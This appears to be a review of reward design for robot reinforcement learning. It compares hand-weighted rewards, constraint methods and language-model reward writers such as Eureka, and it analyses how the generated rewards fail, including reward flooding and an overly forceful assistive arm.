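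On standard simulated tasks, ROGER usually did better than the default weights. A one-legged hopper travelled 20% farther with 57% less torque than it did with the default weights, but it could still fall. Ant, a four-legged robot, used 58% more torque, and its 10% gain in distance could easily be due to chance. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong left out the humanoid because it never learned to walk properly with the settings they used for the other robots. With ROGER, the designer no longer chooses weights but still has to choose limits and find training settings that work.

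Ishihara and colleagues go further and replace the whole reward with constraints, whose weights the training algorithm adjusts. They tested this by training their six-legged robot to stand up. Under five hand-written rewards, the simulated robot never reached the upright pose, but it did with constraints on its final pose and on falling. After they added constraints on floor contact, leg speed and tilt, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

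This comparison doesn't show how much the constraints reduced tuning. The five rewards mostly differ in how they measure the robot's pose, and Ishihara and colleagues don't report searching for better weights for any of them. The constraints also gave the algorithm 13 weights to adjust, one for each of 12 joint positions and one for falling, while the hand-written rewards combined all the joints into a single measure. They also say they aren't claiming that no reward could work.

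The choice of algorithm also became more important. Two of the four algorithms they tried with constraints failed to learn the task. Constraints are harder to use when the goal has no natural limit, such as walking as fast as possible. For those goals, they suggest combining constraints with a reward.

### What the reports leave out

The record of success is strong evidence that hand-weighted rewards are robust enough for practical use. A policy trained with one outperformed the ANYmal robot's conventional controller, and other teams have used them to train policies that climb stairs and control humanoids. But these reports mostly describe the final reward, and Ishihara and colleagues suspect that many published successes took a lot of trial and error that the papers don't mention.

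Hwangbo and colleagues are unusually open about the time they spent, but their figure of "about two days" doesn't show how many rewards they tried or what the failures looked like. Rudin and colleagues describe the dragging legs and odd body heights, but not which weights caused them or how many runs it took to fix them. Another team could copy their final weights without knowing how far it could safely change them.

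Automated searches can also rely on an unstated choice of weights. Kim and colleagues trained with 28 weight combinations for ANYmal and 16 for a heavy robot, then selected among them using a gait score. The score combines torque, speed tracking, tilt and distance covered without explicit weights, which amounts to giving each a weight of 1 in whatever units it has. They didn't test whether people would choose the same gaits, and they couldn't check the heavy robot's result on hardware because they hadn't finished building it.

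Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong do publish their failed settings. They ran a grid search over many combinations of roll and pitch penalties, with at least ten training runs for each, and marked every combination under which the simulated robot fell during training. Small penalties gave higher speeds but often led to falls, while large ones usually made the robot slow. Other engineers can use these results to see how wide the range is between penalties that let the robot fall and penalties that leave it barely moving.

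## Benchmark experiments: rewards written by language models

Researchers were automating reward design long before language models could write code. Singh and colleagues could train agents under all 3,240 of their rewards because the grid world was tiny, but larger problems need a more selective search. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recounts that Niekum, Barto and Spector used an evolutionary search to find short reward programs in 2010, and that Faust, Francis and Mehta tuned the settings of ready-made reward terms on a large scale in 2019. The evolutionary search could invent new terms but needed many training runs. Tuning was more practical but required someone to supply the right terms first.

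A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, can write new reward terms from a description of the task. It can also read the results of a training run and suggest a specific change, whereas an evolutionary search changes programs more or less at random.

### The shared loop

Most methods automate the loop that engineers follow by hand. The language model reads a description of the task and writes one or more reward functions, usually in Python. A program checks that the code runs, and some methods also check that the reward ranks successful episodes above failed ones. A standard algorithm then trains a policy on each reward. The method grades the policies and returns the best reward or rewards to the model with feedback for the next round. If the task comes with a reference reward, the model isn't given it.

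In one round on a button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight rewards that all passed the code check. The policies trained on them ranged from one that never pressed the button to one that pressed it in 89% of attempts. Passing the code check therefore doesn't guarantee a useful reward, which is why these methods spend most of their computing time on training.

Supervised methods take their grades from a measure that comes with the benchmark. Unsupervised methods don't use that measure, and may instead use a vision-language model, which can interpret images, to grade frames from a video of the robot.

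### How Eureka works

The best-known method is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a short task description, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the agent observes. The instructions, which were the same for every task, suggested keeping reward terms within a fixed range and told GPT-4 to return the value of each term as well as the total.

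GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates per round, and each candidate got one training run. The best candidate went back to GPT-4 for revision. A search had five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so each task used up to 400 candidates. Writing many candidates per round guards against bugs. If half of all candidates failed to run, the chance that all 16 in a round would fail would be 1 in 65,536.

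Eureka also records the average value of each reward term at ten points during training, because a benchmark score doesn't show which term caused a problem. It passes these averages to GPT-4 and advises it to rewrite the whole reward if the success rate stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that barely changes, and to rescale any term that is much larger than the others.

One reward for the running humanoid had two terms:

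e^(speed) + e^(torso height)

During training, the speed term rose from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 changed the terms to e^(speed/5) and e^(height/10) and added a penalty for effort. The benchmark score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The two terms now had similar average values, but they still weren't equally influential. Under the first reward, slowing from 5 to 4 metres per second loses 94 points, and lowering the torso from 1.2 to 0.8 metres loses 1.1. Under the second, the losses are 0.49 and 0.04. The change in speed still matters about 11 times as much as the change in height, down from 86 times.

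GPT-4's explanation of a change can also be wrong even when the score improves. For a robot hand that had to turn an object, it added a penalty for spinning the object faster than 5 radians per second:

penalty = e^(−10 × (speed − 5))

The penalty is close to 1 just above 5 radians per second but falls to 0.00005 at 6, so a fast spin is barely penalized. GPT-4's output described this as a penalty for large speeds, and the score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. The new reward was the best of up to 16 candidates with one training run each, so luck may explain some of the improvement.

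### Eureka's results in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks, nine with various robots and 20 with a pair of human-like hands. They trained five new policies on each final reward, which reduces the effect of a lucky run during the search. They report that Eureka outperformed the human-written reference rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%.

The 83% probably includes ties. In the paper's detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in the first group and 15 of the 20 in the second, a total of 24 out of 29 (83%).

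To compute the average, Ma and colleagues rescaled each task's result so that 0 matches training on the benchmark score alone and 1 matches training on the human reward, then limited the rescaled values to between 0 and 3. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet scored 11.98 before the limit. A task with that score would add 38 percentage points to the average improvement across 29 tasks, but the limit reduces this to 7.

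The cabinet reward is a sum of three terms without explicit weights. Two terms reward the gripper and its fingers for being near the handle, and each is at most 1. The third is e^(20 × opening), which reaches about 2,400 when the drawer is open far enough to count as a success, so the 20 in the exponent acts like a very large weight.

Ma and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Two rounds of 16 candidates worked better than one round of 32, so revision helped even when the total number of candidates stayed the same. Removing the feedback on individual reward terms lowered the average score on the first nine tasks by 28.6%. Rewards written by GPT-3.5, an older model, did worse than GPT-4's but still matched or beat the human-written ones on most of those tasks.

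### Other ways to use a language model

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave GPT-4 the narrower job of choosing from a list of ready-made reward terms and setting a weight and a target for each. GPT-4 first described the motion in words by filling in a template, then turned the description into code. One term, for instance, penalizes the distance between the robot's body height and a target, so GPT-4 could make a robot stand up by raising the target.

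Their method uses a planner, rather than a trained policy, to repeatedly calculate the actions that would earn the most reward, so the user sees the motion immediately and can type a correction. The method reliably handled 90% of 17 tasks on a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a human-like hand, compared with 50% for a method in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills.

Ma and colleagues found that a version of this approach did much worse than Eureka on the two-handed tasks. But their version gave every term the same weight, whereas GPT-4 set the weights in the original. Their version also trained policies instead of using the planner, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well a language model can choose weights.

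Even with good weights, a sum of ready-made terms may be too simple. *Text2Reward* (2023) lets a language model write rewards with conditions, such as a reward for lifting an object that applies only once the gripper holds it. A person can also watch the trained robot and suggest changes. To test whether conditions matter, the researchers removed them from expert-written rewards, leaving plain sums. These sums did about as well as the model's rewards on three short tasks, including lifting a cube and turning a tap, but failed on three harder ones. Removing a condition changes how often a term applies, so different weights might have made some of the sums work.

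*DrEureka* (2024) extends Eureka to real robots. The language model writes the reward and chooses how much to vary physical properties such as friction during training. Its instructions for the reward also ask for safe motion. Varying physical properties, called domain randomization, helps a policy cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. The researchers compared the results with two human-designed set-ups, then tried a task with no existing set-up, in which a four-legged robot had to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

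Other tasks, such as driving, have no obvious benchmark score. For these, *REvolve* (2024) converts people's choices between videos of trained agents into ratings like those used in chess. It also keeps a population of rewards rather than only the best one. GPT-4 changes one reward or combines two, guided by people's written comments.

A language model can also focus on adjusting the weights in a reward function. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ERFSL*, summarize a method first described in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024). The model writes a term for each of the user's requirements, corrects any errors in the code, and then adjusts the weights after reading a summary of each training run. On one simulated task, the method took an average of 5.2 rounds to meet the requirements even when one weight was initially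 off by a factor of 500. Halving or doubling that weight each round would take nine rounds to correct it.

This suggests that a language model can make large, sensible changes to a weight that is far off. But if no weight selects the behaviour the designer wants, as in the walking example, a search limited to weights will fail even with a language model.

### Six methods under the same conditions

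These studies used different tasks, models and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* put 14 published methods into one software framework and compared six of them on 21 tasks from four sets of benchmarks. Ten tasks use a robot arm, five are standard MuJoCo problems, four involve helping a person with activities such as eating or brushing teeth, and two require a humanoid to walk or crawl.

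Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards. Every method except CARD had five rounds of eight candidates and so trained 40 policies per search.

| Method | How it searches | What ranks the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward of the last round | Success rate or reference reward |
| REvolve | Changes and combines rewards from a population | Success rate or reference reward |
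| RF-Agent | Explores a branching tree of earlier rewards | Success rate or reference reward |
| R* | Moves terms between rewards and refits their numbers | Success rate or reference reward |
| CARD | Revises one reward at a time | No ranking |
| RDA | Revises the best reward, using feedback on parts of the task | A vision-language model's rating |

REvolve did best on every set of benchmarks except the humanoid tasks, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest by more than the margin of error. The researchers tested CARD only on the robot-arm and MuJoCo tasks, and it trained just four policies per search. It did worse than the others, but by less than you would expect from the tenfold difference in training.

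REvolve's result is evidence for keeping a population of rewards but not for asking people to judge videos, because the researchers used an automated version that ranked rewards by a numerical score. They also divided the population into three groups instead of the original 13, because 13 would have left most groups with a single reward.

### Which design choices help?

The same researchers tested 30 design choices by switching each on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, where it applied. They used nine tasks and five runs per setting. Only four choices clearly helped:

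- grading the policy from the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- giving the model a summary of the results
- ranking rewards by success at the task
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

If "clearly" means that the entire 95% confidence interval is above zero, then on average fewer than one of 30 useless choices would pass by chance, so most of the four are probably real improvements. The other 26 may still have benefits too small to detect with nine tasks.

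One of those 26 is feedback on individual reward terms, which had seemed important in Eureka. The later experiment used different tasks and a much newer model, which may be able to diagnose a reward with less feedback. Also, removing this feedback in Eureka's test left GPT-4 with only the benchmark score, whereas the later methods could supply other information.

A separate test with Eureka compared ways of using a fixed number of training runs. With 16 candidate rewards, results were similar on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks whether the model wrote all 16 at once or revised one reward 16 times. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results. Revision seems to help mainly when the first attempts don't already solve the task.

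The researchers then built a method of their own, ERA-U, from RDA. They tried 24 combinations on four robot-arm tasks and stopped when one raised the average success rate by 0.21. ERA-U makes five additions:

- The model describes its idea before writing the code.
- The method grades each policy at its best point in training.
- The judge gives a continuous score.
- The judge sees numerical readings of the robot's state as well as video.
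- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

ERA-S is identical except that it ranks rewards by the reference reward or, on the robot-arm tasks, by success. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and this order held after the researchers removed the tasks they had used for development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA, but the difference between ERA-U and REvolve was too small to rank them with confidence. Results varied more by task. Excluding one task that every method solved, ERA-S had the highest average on nine of the other 20 tasks, and one of the older methods had the highest on seven.

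ERA-U and ERA-S also start each policy from the best one found so far, as RDA does, while the other methods train from scratch. Some of their advantage could therefore come from longer training instead of better rewards. Longer training is unlikely to explain all of the advantage, because starting from the best policy wasn't among the four choices that clearly helped, and RDA also trained this way.

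### Later rounds mainly change the weights

Additional rounds brought diminishing returns for all six methods. The likely reason, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, is that most of the generated rewards are still weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients instead of changing the structure. Much of the language model's work is therefore the same weight tuning that engineers did by hand.

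The researchers also used EPIC distance to measure how far the generated rewards were from the reference rewards. This measure ignores potential-based shaping and compares the values two rewards assign to the same movements. A distance of 0 means that the two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards are usually about 0.7 apart. On the robot-arm tasks, the best rewards from four methods had average distances of 0.2 to 0.3. On MuJoCo tasks, the distances were mostly between 0.3 and 0.45.

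Revision didn't generally bring the rewards closer to the reference. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. The correlation between this distance and the policy's benchmark score was close to zero, so a designer can't judge a generated reward by how much it resembles a hand-written one.

Ma and colleagues had found that Eureka's rewards mostly correlated weakly with human rewards, and sometimes negatively. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Ma and colleagues compared raw reward values from the whole of training, including clumsy early attempts, and didn't remove shaping. The later study looked at movements by policies that could already do the task.

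### Are the comparisons with human rewards fair?

A supervised method needs a score before it can begin. Benchmark designers supply one, but an engineer with a new robot has to write their own. In the October 2026 comparison, on every set of benchmarks except the robot-arm tasks, the supervised methods used the hand-written reference reward to rank candidates and choose which to keep. The language model was not given that reward.

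Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) call this Eureka's key limitation in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. In their method, the language model writes its own measures of success from a description of the system and the task. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, with less prior information. They found that the average candidate fails, so the method needs several runs to find a good one. A user still has to decide whether the model's measures capture what the task requires.

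The score also gives the search an advantage over the human reward. Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on a MuJoCo humanoid and graded the policies on forward speed alone. Eureka's reward led to a score of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for the official reward. But the official reward wasn't written to maximise speed alone; the current Gymnasium version, for example, also includes a large alive bonus. The designers of the official reward may have wanted a different balance between speed and other goals.

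The amount of computation differs too. Each Eureka search took up to a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, and the reported results generally come from the best of five searches. In the October 2026 comparison, a search on a humanoid task averaged about 24 hours on one newer processor. Nobody recorded how many drafts the human rewards took.

Ma and colleagues used the human rewards as published. Tuning the weights of those rewards with the same number of training runs would show how much of Eureka's advantage came from the language model and how much from trying hundreds of candidates. In a related test, Eureka began with a human reward and revised it. On every task they selected, the revised reward did better than both the human reward and Eureka's own. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which measurements matter but are less good at combining them.

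Some human-written rewards were also weak. Policies trained with the one for pouring from a kettle succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 91% for a revised version. The original gave credit for bringing the spout to the bucket only when the fingertips of both hands were close to the handles. In one training run, the left hand was on average too far away, so the robot was seldom rewarded for moving the spout toward the bucket.

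A single weak baseline can dominate an average. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that gives copies of a language model different roles. One looks for new ideas, another makes cautious corrections and a third combines good rewards. The paper compares this method with three earlier ones on 14 tasks, all using Qwen3-Max. For six of these tasks, it reports scores on a scale similar to Eureka's but without an upper limit. The human reward for opening a cabinet scored 0.123, while R2E's scored a perfect 1, which counts as 8.1 on this scale.

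| Method | Average of six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Human reward | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

(The averages follow from the published results for each task. The paper prints 1.85 for REvolve, which doesn't match its own figures.)

Without the cabinet, R2E's lead over the human rewards shrinks from 149% to 36%. The ranking of the methods stays the same, but it differs from the October 2026 comparison, where REvolve did better than RF-Agent. The researchers' own method ranked first in both studies, although each study used the same language model for all the methods it compared.

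Other conditions favour the human rewards. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' training settings, which the benchmark designers had tuned to work well with the reference rewards. A reward that suits one set-up can do badly in another, so Eureka's rewards might have scored higher with settings tuned for them.

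## Failure analyses: how rewards written by language models go wrong

Most rewards written by language models never appear in published results, because the search discards them after policies trained on them perform badly. A few recent studies have examined the discarded rewards, or looked more closely at the ones the search kept, to find out what goes wrong.

### How many rewards fail?

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted failures on 20 simulated tasks in *Causal Reward World Models*. In these tasks, two human-like hands must throw, pour, stack or open things. The rewards came from Eureka and from URDP, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. URDP combines a language model's revisions with Bayesian optimization, a statistical search.

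| Method | No useful signal | Exploited without success | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% | 68.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% | 82.7% |

Yang and colleagues judged each reward by two training curves, reward and success rate. If both stayed near zero, the reward gave no useful signal. If the reward climbed while success stayed low, the agent had exploited it. The paper describes these patterns in words and gives no numerical cut-off or total number of rewards, so another team might get different percentages from the same curves. Yang and colleagues also propose a competing method, which looks better if existing methods fail often, and they do not report the same failure rates for it.

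The percentages cover all the rewards the methods generated, including those the search later rejected. In a round of 16 candidates, Eureka would produce on average about two exploited rewards and three useless ones, and would normally discard them because it ranks candidates by success. The failure rate among final rewards should therefore be much lower, at least for failures that the success measure can detect.

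In a task that required opening a pair of scissors, the language model's reward included a term for how far the scissors were open, and the agent exploited it by holding them slightly open and collecting the reward repeatedly. If the term rose steadily with the opening, wide-open scissors would have earned more per step. So unless opening them fully ended the episode, the agent may just have been stuck at a partial solution. In another task, the hands had to lift a pot, and the model rewarded the pot's upward speed at each instant. Yang and colleagues blame this term for a noisy signal from which the agent learned nothing.

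Their remedy is to learn from many training runs which terms affect success, then tell the language model to give the others a weight of zero. They trained 4,200 policies, using 30 sets of weights for each of about 140 reward functions. In a published extract where the terms stayed the same, raising the weight on grasping from 0.15 to 0.5 increased one task's score from 0.19 to 0.42. Raising the weight on the object's position from 0.2 to 0.5 then increased the score to 0.46, but a weight of 0.8 lowered it to 0.38. Each set of weights had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

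They also tested their rewards on recordings of a person operating a real robot. The rewards gave the successful attempt a higher average than the failed one in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards that a language model wrote without this guidance. But the person wasn't trying to maximise the reward, so this test could miss loopholes that only a trained agent would find.

### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

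In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) read generated rewards to classify their faults. They worked mainly with MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles, where the agent normally gets a reward only for finishing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote most of the shaping terms.

One of the most damaging faults was reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. In DoorKey 8×8, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated reward added 0.02 for every forward move, and the agent walked in circles and completed the task in about 5% of episodes.

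Suppose that finishing earns 1 and ends the episode, and that four out of five moves on a circular route go forward. Circling then earns 0.016 per step on average. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an unlimited run is worth

0.016 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.6

An agent next to the goal would give up 1.6 in reward to collect 1, so it does better by walking away. A time limit makes circling less valuable, but an untrained agent also starts collecting the bonus with its first steps and almost never reaches the goal by chance.

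The other common fault was misreading the interface. The language model assigned the wrong meaning to an action number or used information that the simulator didn't provide. For example, MiniGrid numbers its seven actions from 0, so the sixth action, which opens doors, is number 5. A model that counted from 1 would write 6 and reward the agent for the "done" action instead. These errors disappeared from the tested rewards when Wang and colleagues gave the model a full description of the interface, so they were probably due more to missing documentation than to poor reward design. Less often, the shaping reward was too weak to have any effect.

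The table gives success rates on five of the nine grid tasks, averaged over ten runs. In the refined version, the language model could revise its reward up to three times after short trial runs.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first reward | After refinement | Hand-written shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
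| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On LavaGap, where the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava, the model's first reward hurt performance, and refinement recovered only part of the loss. On FourRooms, every kind of shaping, including hand-written shaping, lowered the average. In both tasks, agents without shaping already succeeded fairly often, so extra reward terms could help less and could still distract the agent.

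The average success rate of 58.3% on DoorKey 8×8 has a standard deviation of 47 percentage points, so most runs either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated rewards with five random starting points each. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation on DoorKey 8×8, but only 7% on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. Both estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that rewriting the reward can fix a failing grid-world agent, while a failed run on Hopper often has another cause.

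### Does diagnosis repair them?

After each trial run of 500 episodes, a program flags possible reward hacking if the average reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%, or weak shaping if both are below 0.1. The language model receives these warnings, the results and its old code, and writes a new version.

Much of the benefit came from telling the model what kinds of mistakes to avoid. On KeyCorridor, agents succeeded 11.5% of the time when the model was given only the numerical results and 70.7% when its instructions also listed common faults. Adding the specific warnings raised this to 86.7%, but this increase is small enough to be due to chance.

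Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison with three language models and two tasks. They gave each model the full interface description and the list of faults from the start, then compared its first reward with the refined version of the same reward.

| Model | Task | First reward | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
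| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey 8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey 8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Six independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. None of the six differences remained significant.

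The tests had too little power to show that refinement is useless. With Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four of the ten runs improved and six stayed the same. The probability that four differences of this size would all point the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so the result couldn't have been significant even without the correction. The first rewards were often good enough to leave little room for improvement, which supports using better instructions and stronger models.

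Diagnosis can also make a reward worse. In a small test on KeyCorridor, removing the check for reward hacking raised success from 71% to 100%. An agent that has learned to fetch the key but can't yet open the door earns a high reward without succeeding, as does an agent that is exploiting the reward. The same ambiguity affects Yang and colleagues' count, although they looked at the whole training curve.

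The check failed completely on simulated running tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot ran, and it warned of reward hacking after every trial. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward. Replacing the check with one that followed the trend in returns stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve the robot's running.

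### What human raters saw

A reliable measure of success is enough to detect the failures described so far. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also looks for failures that the measure misses. Two of its researchers watched 257 video clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed the task and, except on the MuJoCo tasks, how natural the behaviour looked. They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. The table shows their completion ratings and the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

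| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a person | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The raters mostly agreed with the benchmark about whether a robot arm had pressed a button or opened a drawer. On the humanoid tasks, where the score was the reference reward, the raters thought the robots did much worse than the score indicated.

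All nine humanoid policies that passed 75% of the reference reward looked unnatural, so the score failed to screen out strange gaits. This agrees with the high rewards for the scripted backward hop and rocking motion. The nine policies don't show that optimizing for a high score made the gait stranger, because nearly all the other policies looked unnatural too. Of the 73 naturalness ratings on these tasks, 70 were the lowest mark.

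Naturalness is partly a matter of taste. Across all the tasks, the correlation between the two raters was 0.83 for completion but 0.54 for naturalness. However, both were highly confident about every humanoid rating. Unnatural behaviour was far from universal on other tasks. Of 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings.

### A press of three kilonewtons

One policy in the same study controlled a simulated robot arm that scratches a patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers cite an international safety standard for robots that work near people and conclude that this force would cause severe pain. The policy scored badly on the benchmark's separate measure of the patient's preferences.

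The reference reward already included terms for contact force, along with distance, orientation, speed and effort, so a designer couldn't have fixed this case by adding a missing force term. The fault may lie in the weight on force or in how the force terms count a brief peak. If a penalty depends on the average force over an episode of 1,000 steps, a force of 3,000 newtons lasting five steps raises the average by only 15 newtons, whereas a penalty on the highest force would count the full 3,000.

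A person watching the video would have trouble noticing excessive force. In a typical robot simulator, bodies are rigid, so skin doesn't dent and a light touch can look the same as a crushing one. The camera may also be too far away to show whether the tool is touching the patient. This probably explains why the raters' scores were higher than the benchmark's on the assistive tasks.

Speed is hard to judge from sampled frames. The vision-language model that judged policies in this study saw 20 frames from each clip. In a 1,000-step episode, that is one frame every 50 steps, so the model can miss a short jerk or several quick leg movements. If the camera follows the robot, a still frame also shows little about its speed. The human raters saw continuous video, but their ratings still agreed less well with the benchmark on the MuJoCo tasks, many of which depend on speed or distance, than on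 the robot arm tasks.

On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on the model's ratings may therefore have trouble telling a good policy from a better one. But a rating that differs from the benchmark isn't always wrong. For example, a policy that hops backward deserves a low rating for walking, even if its benchmark score is high.

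The researchers recommend giving a judge the measurements that matter, such as speed, along with the video. Checking what the judge can see also helps. When people inspected the clips, they found that some camera angles hid the outcome the judge was supposed to rate, so the team rendered those clips again.

### Asking for safe motion

*DrEureka* tested a different instruction, asking GPT-4 to include terms for stability and smoothness from the start. In simulation, a robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring rewards tends to favour rewards without safety terms. The researchers decided against adding penalties afterwards, because a penalty too large relative to the other terms can make the robot overly cautious.

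They then ran the policies on a real Unitree Go1 quadruped along a five-metre track. The target speed was 2 metres per second.

| Reward and training | Average speed (metres per second) | Average distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, no safety instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Safety instruction | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Safety instruction and varied physics, average of 16 set-ups | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Human-written reward and varied physics | 1.32 | 4.17 |

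The relevant comparison is between the first two rows, because neither policy trained with varied physical properties. The robot couldn't walk with the first reward and covered most of the track with the second. This is evidence that a reward can produce a high score in simulation and still be useless, but the comparison covers only one task and one selected reward of each kind. Another search without the instruction might have produced a reward that worked.

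Policies can also fail on the real robot for reasons other than the reward. In another test, the team kept the safe reward but let GPT-4 choose how much to vary the physical properties without first telling it which ranges the robot could handle. Fifteen of the 16 resulting policies moved jerkily and dangerously, often triggering the motors' protective cut-off. The average speed was 0.09 metres per second.

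### Old failures and new ones

Reward flooding is the same failure as in the case of the boat that circled for points, and the failure with the scissors reward is similar. The scratching arm shows that a policy can still earn a high reward while doing something that a force penalty should discourage. None of these studies counts agents that avoid penalties by not attempting the task. Yang and colleagues may have classed some of the rewards that cause this behavior as giving no useful signal, because a robot that stands still can also have a reward and success rate near zero.

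Language models misread interfaces, and people make similar mistakes. In one of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited, the penalty for damage was so small that the designer may have assumed the wrong units. A language model may make such errors more often when it has only a short description of a simulator, whereas an engineer can look up what an action does or try it out.

The more distinctive failures come from the automated loop. A false alarm can lead a language model to remove a reward term that was working, and a bad camera angle can lead an automatic judge to rank the wrong policy higher. An engineer could make either mistake but would have a chance to notice it before the next round of training, whereas an automated search carries the error directly into the next reward.

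### From the weights to the score

Ranking rewards by a score works only if the score is accurate. Suppose one in 100 generated rewards produces a policy that exploits a flaw in the score and outscores every policy that does the task as intended. A search that trains 40 policies has a 33% chance of finding at least one such reward, and a search that trains 400 has a 98% chance. A larger search is therefore more likely to select a policy that exploits the score, even though it also finds better policies that do the task as intended.

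For some tasks, the search ranks policies by a reference reward that a person wrote by hand. The language model writes new weights, but the person's weights in the reference reward still help determine which of the new ones the search keeps.

Moving the problem from the training reward to the score can still make it easier, because a score only has to compare finished policies. It doesn't have to guide an agent that can't yet do the task, so it can be as simple as whether the drawer is open. The raters agreed closely with the benchmark on robot-arm tasks, which suggests that such scores work well. Walking naturally or scratching gently is harder to reduce to a single event.

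Selection on a score can't explain all the strange behaviour. None of the methods in the October 2026 study produced consistently successful and natural behaviour on the humanoid and assistive tasks, including the two that never used the benchmark's score or reference reward. The researchers expect stronger search methods to widen the gap between score and naturalness unless the feedback includes naturalness, but they didn't test this. One could test it directly by running the same search with different scores and having people rate the winners' behaviour without knowing which score was used.

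Defenders of automated design can argue, with some evidence, that better feedback and human review catch many of these failures. A full interface description eliminated the interface errors that Wang and colleagues checked for, and a reward written from a prompt that asked for safe motion worked on a real robot. A person watching the humanoids would have rejected most of them within seconds, and reviewing only the winner of each search takes far less time than designing a reward by hand.

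Review works less well for quantities that people can't see, such as contact force, and reviewers' stated confidence may not show which of their ratings are unreliable. In the October 2026 study, low-confidence ratings were slightly closer to the benchmark score than medium-confidence ones, although the difference could be due to chance. A program can check contact force instead, because the simulator already calculates it at every step. A search could then reject any policy whose peak force exceeds a safe limit, provided that someone sets one.
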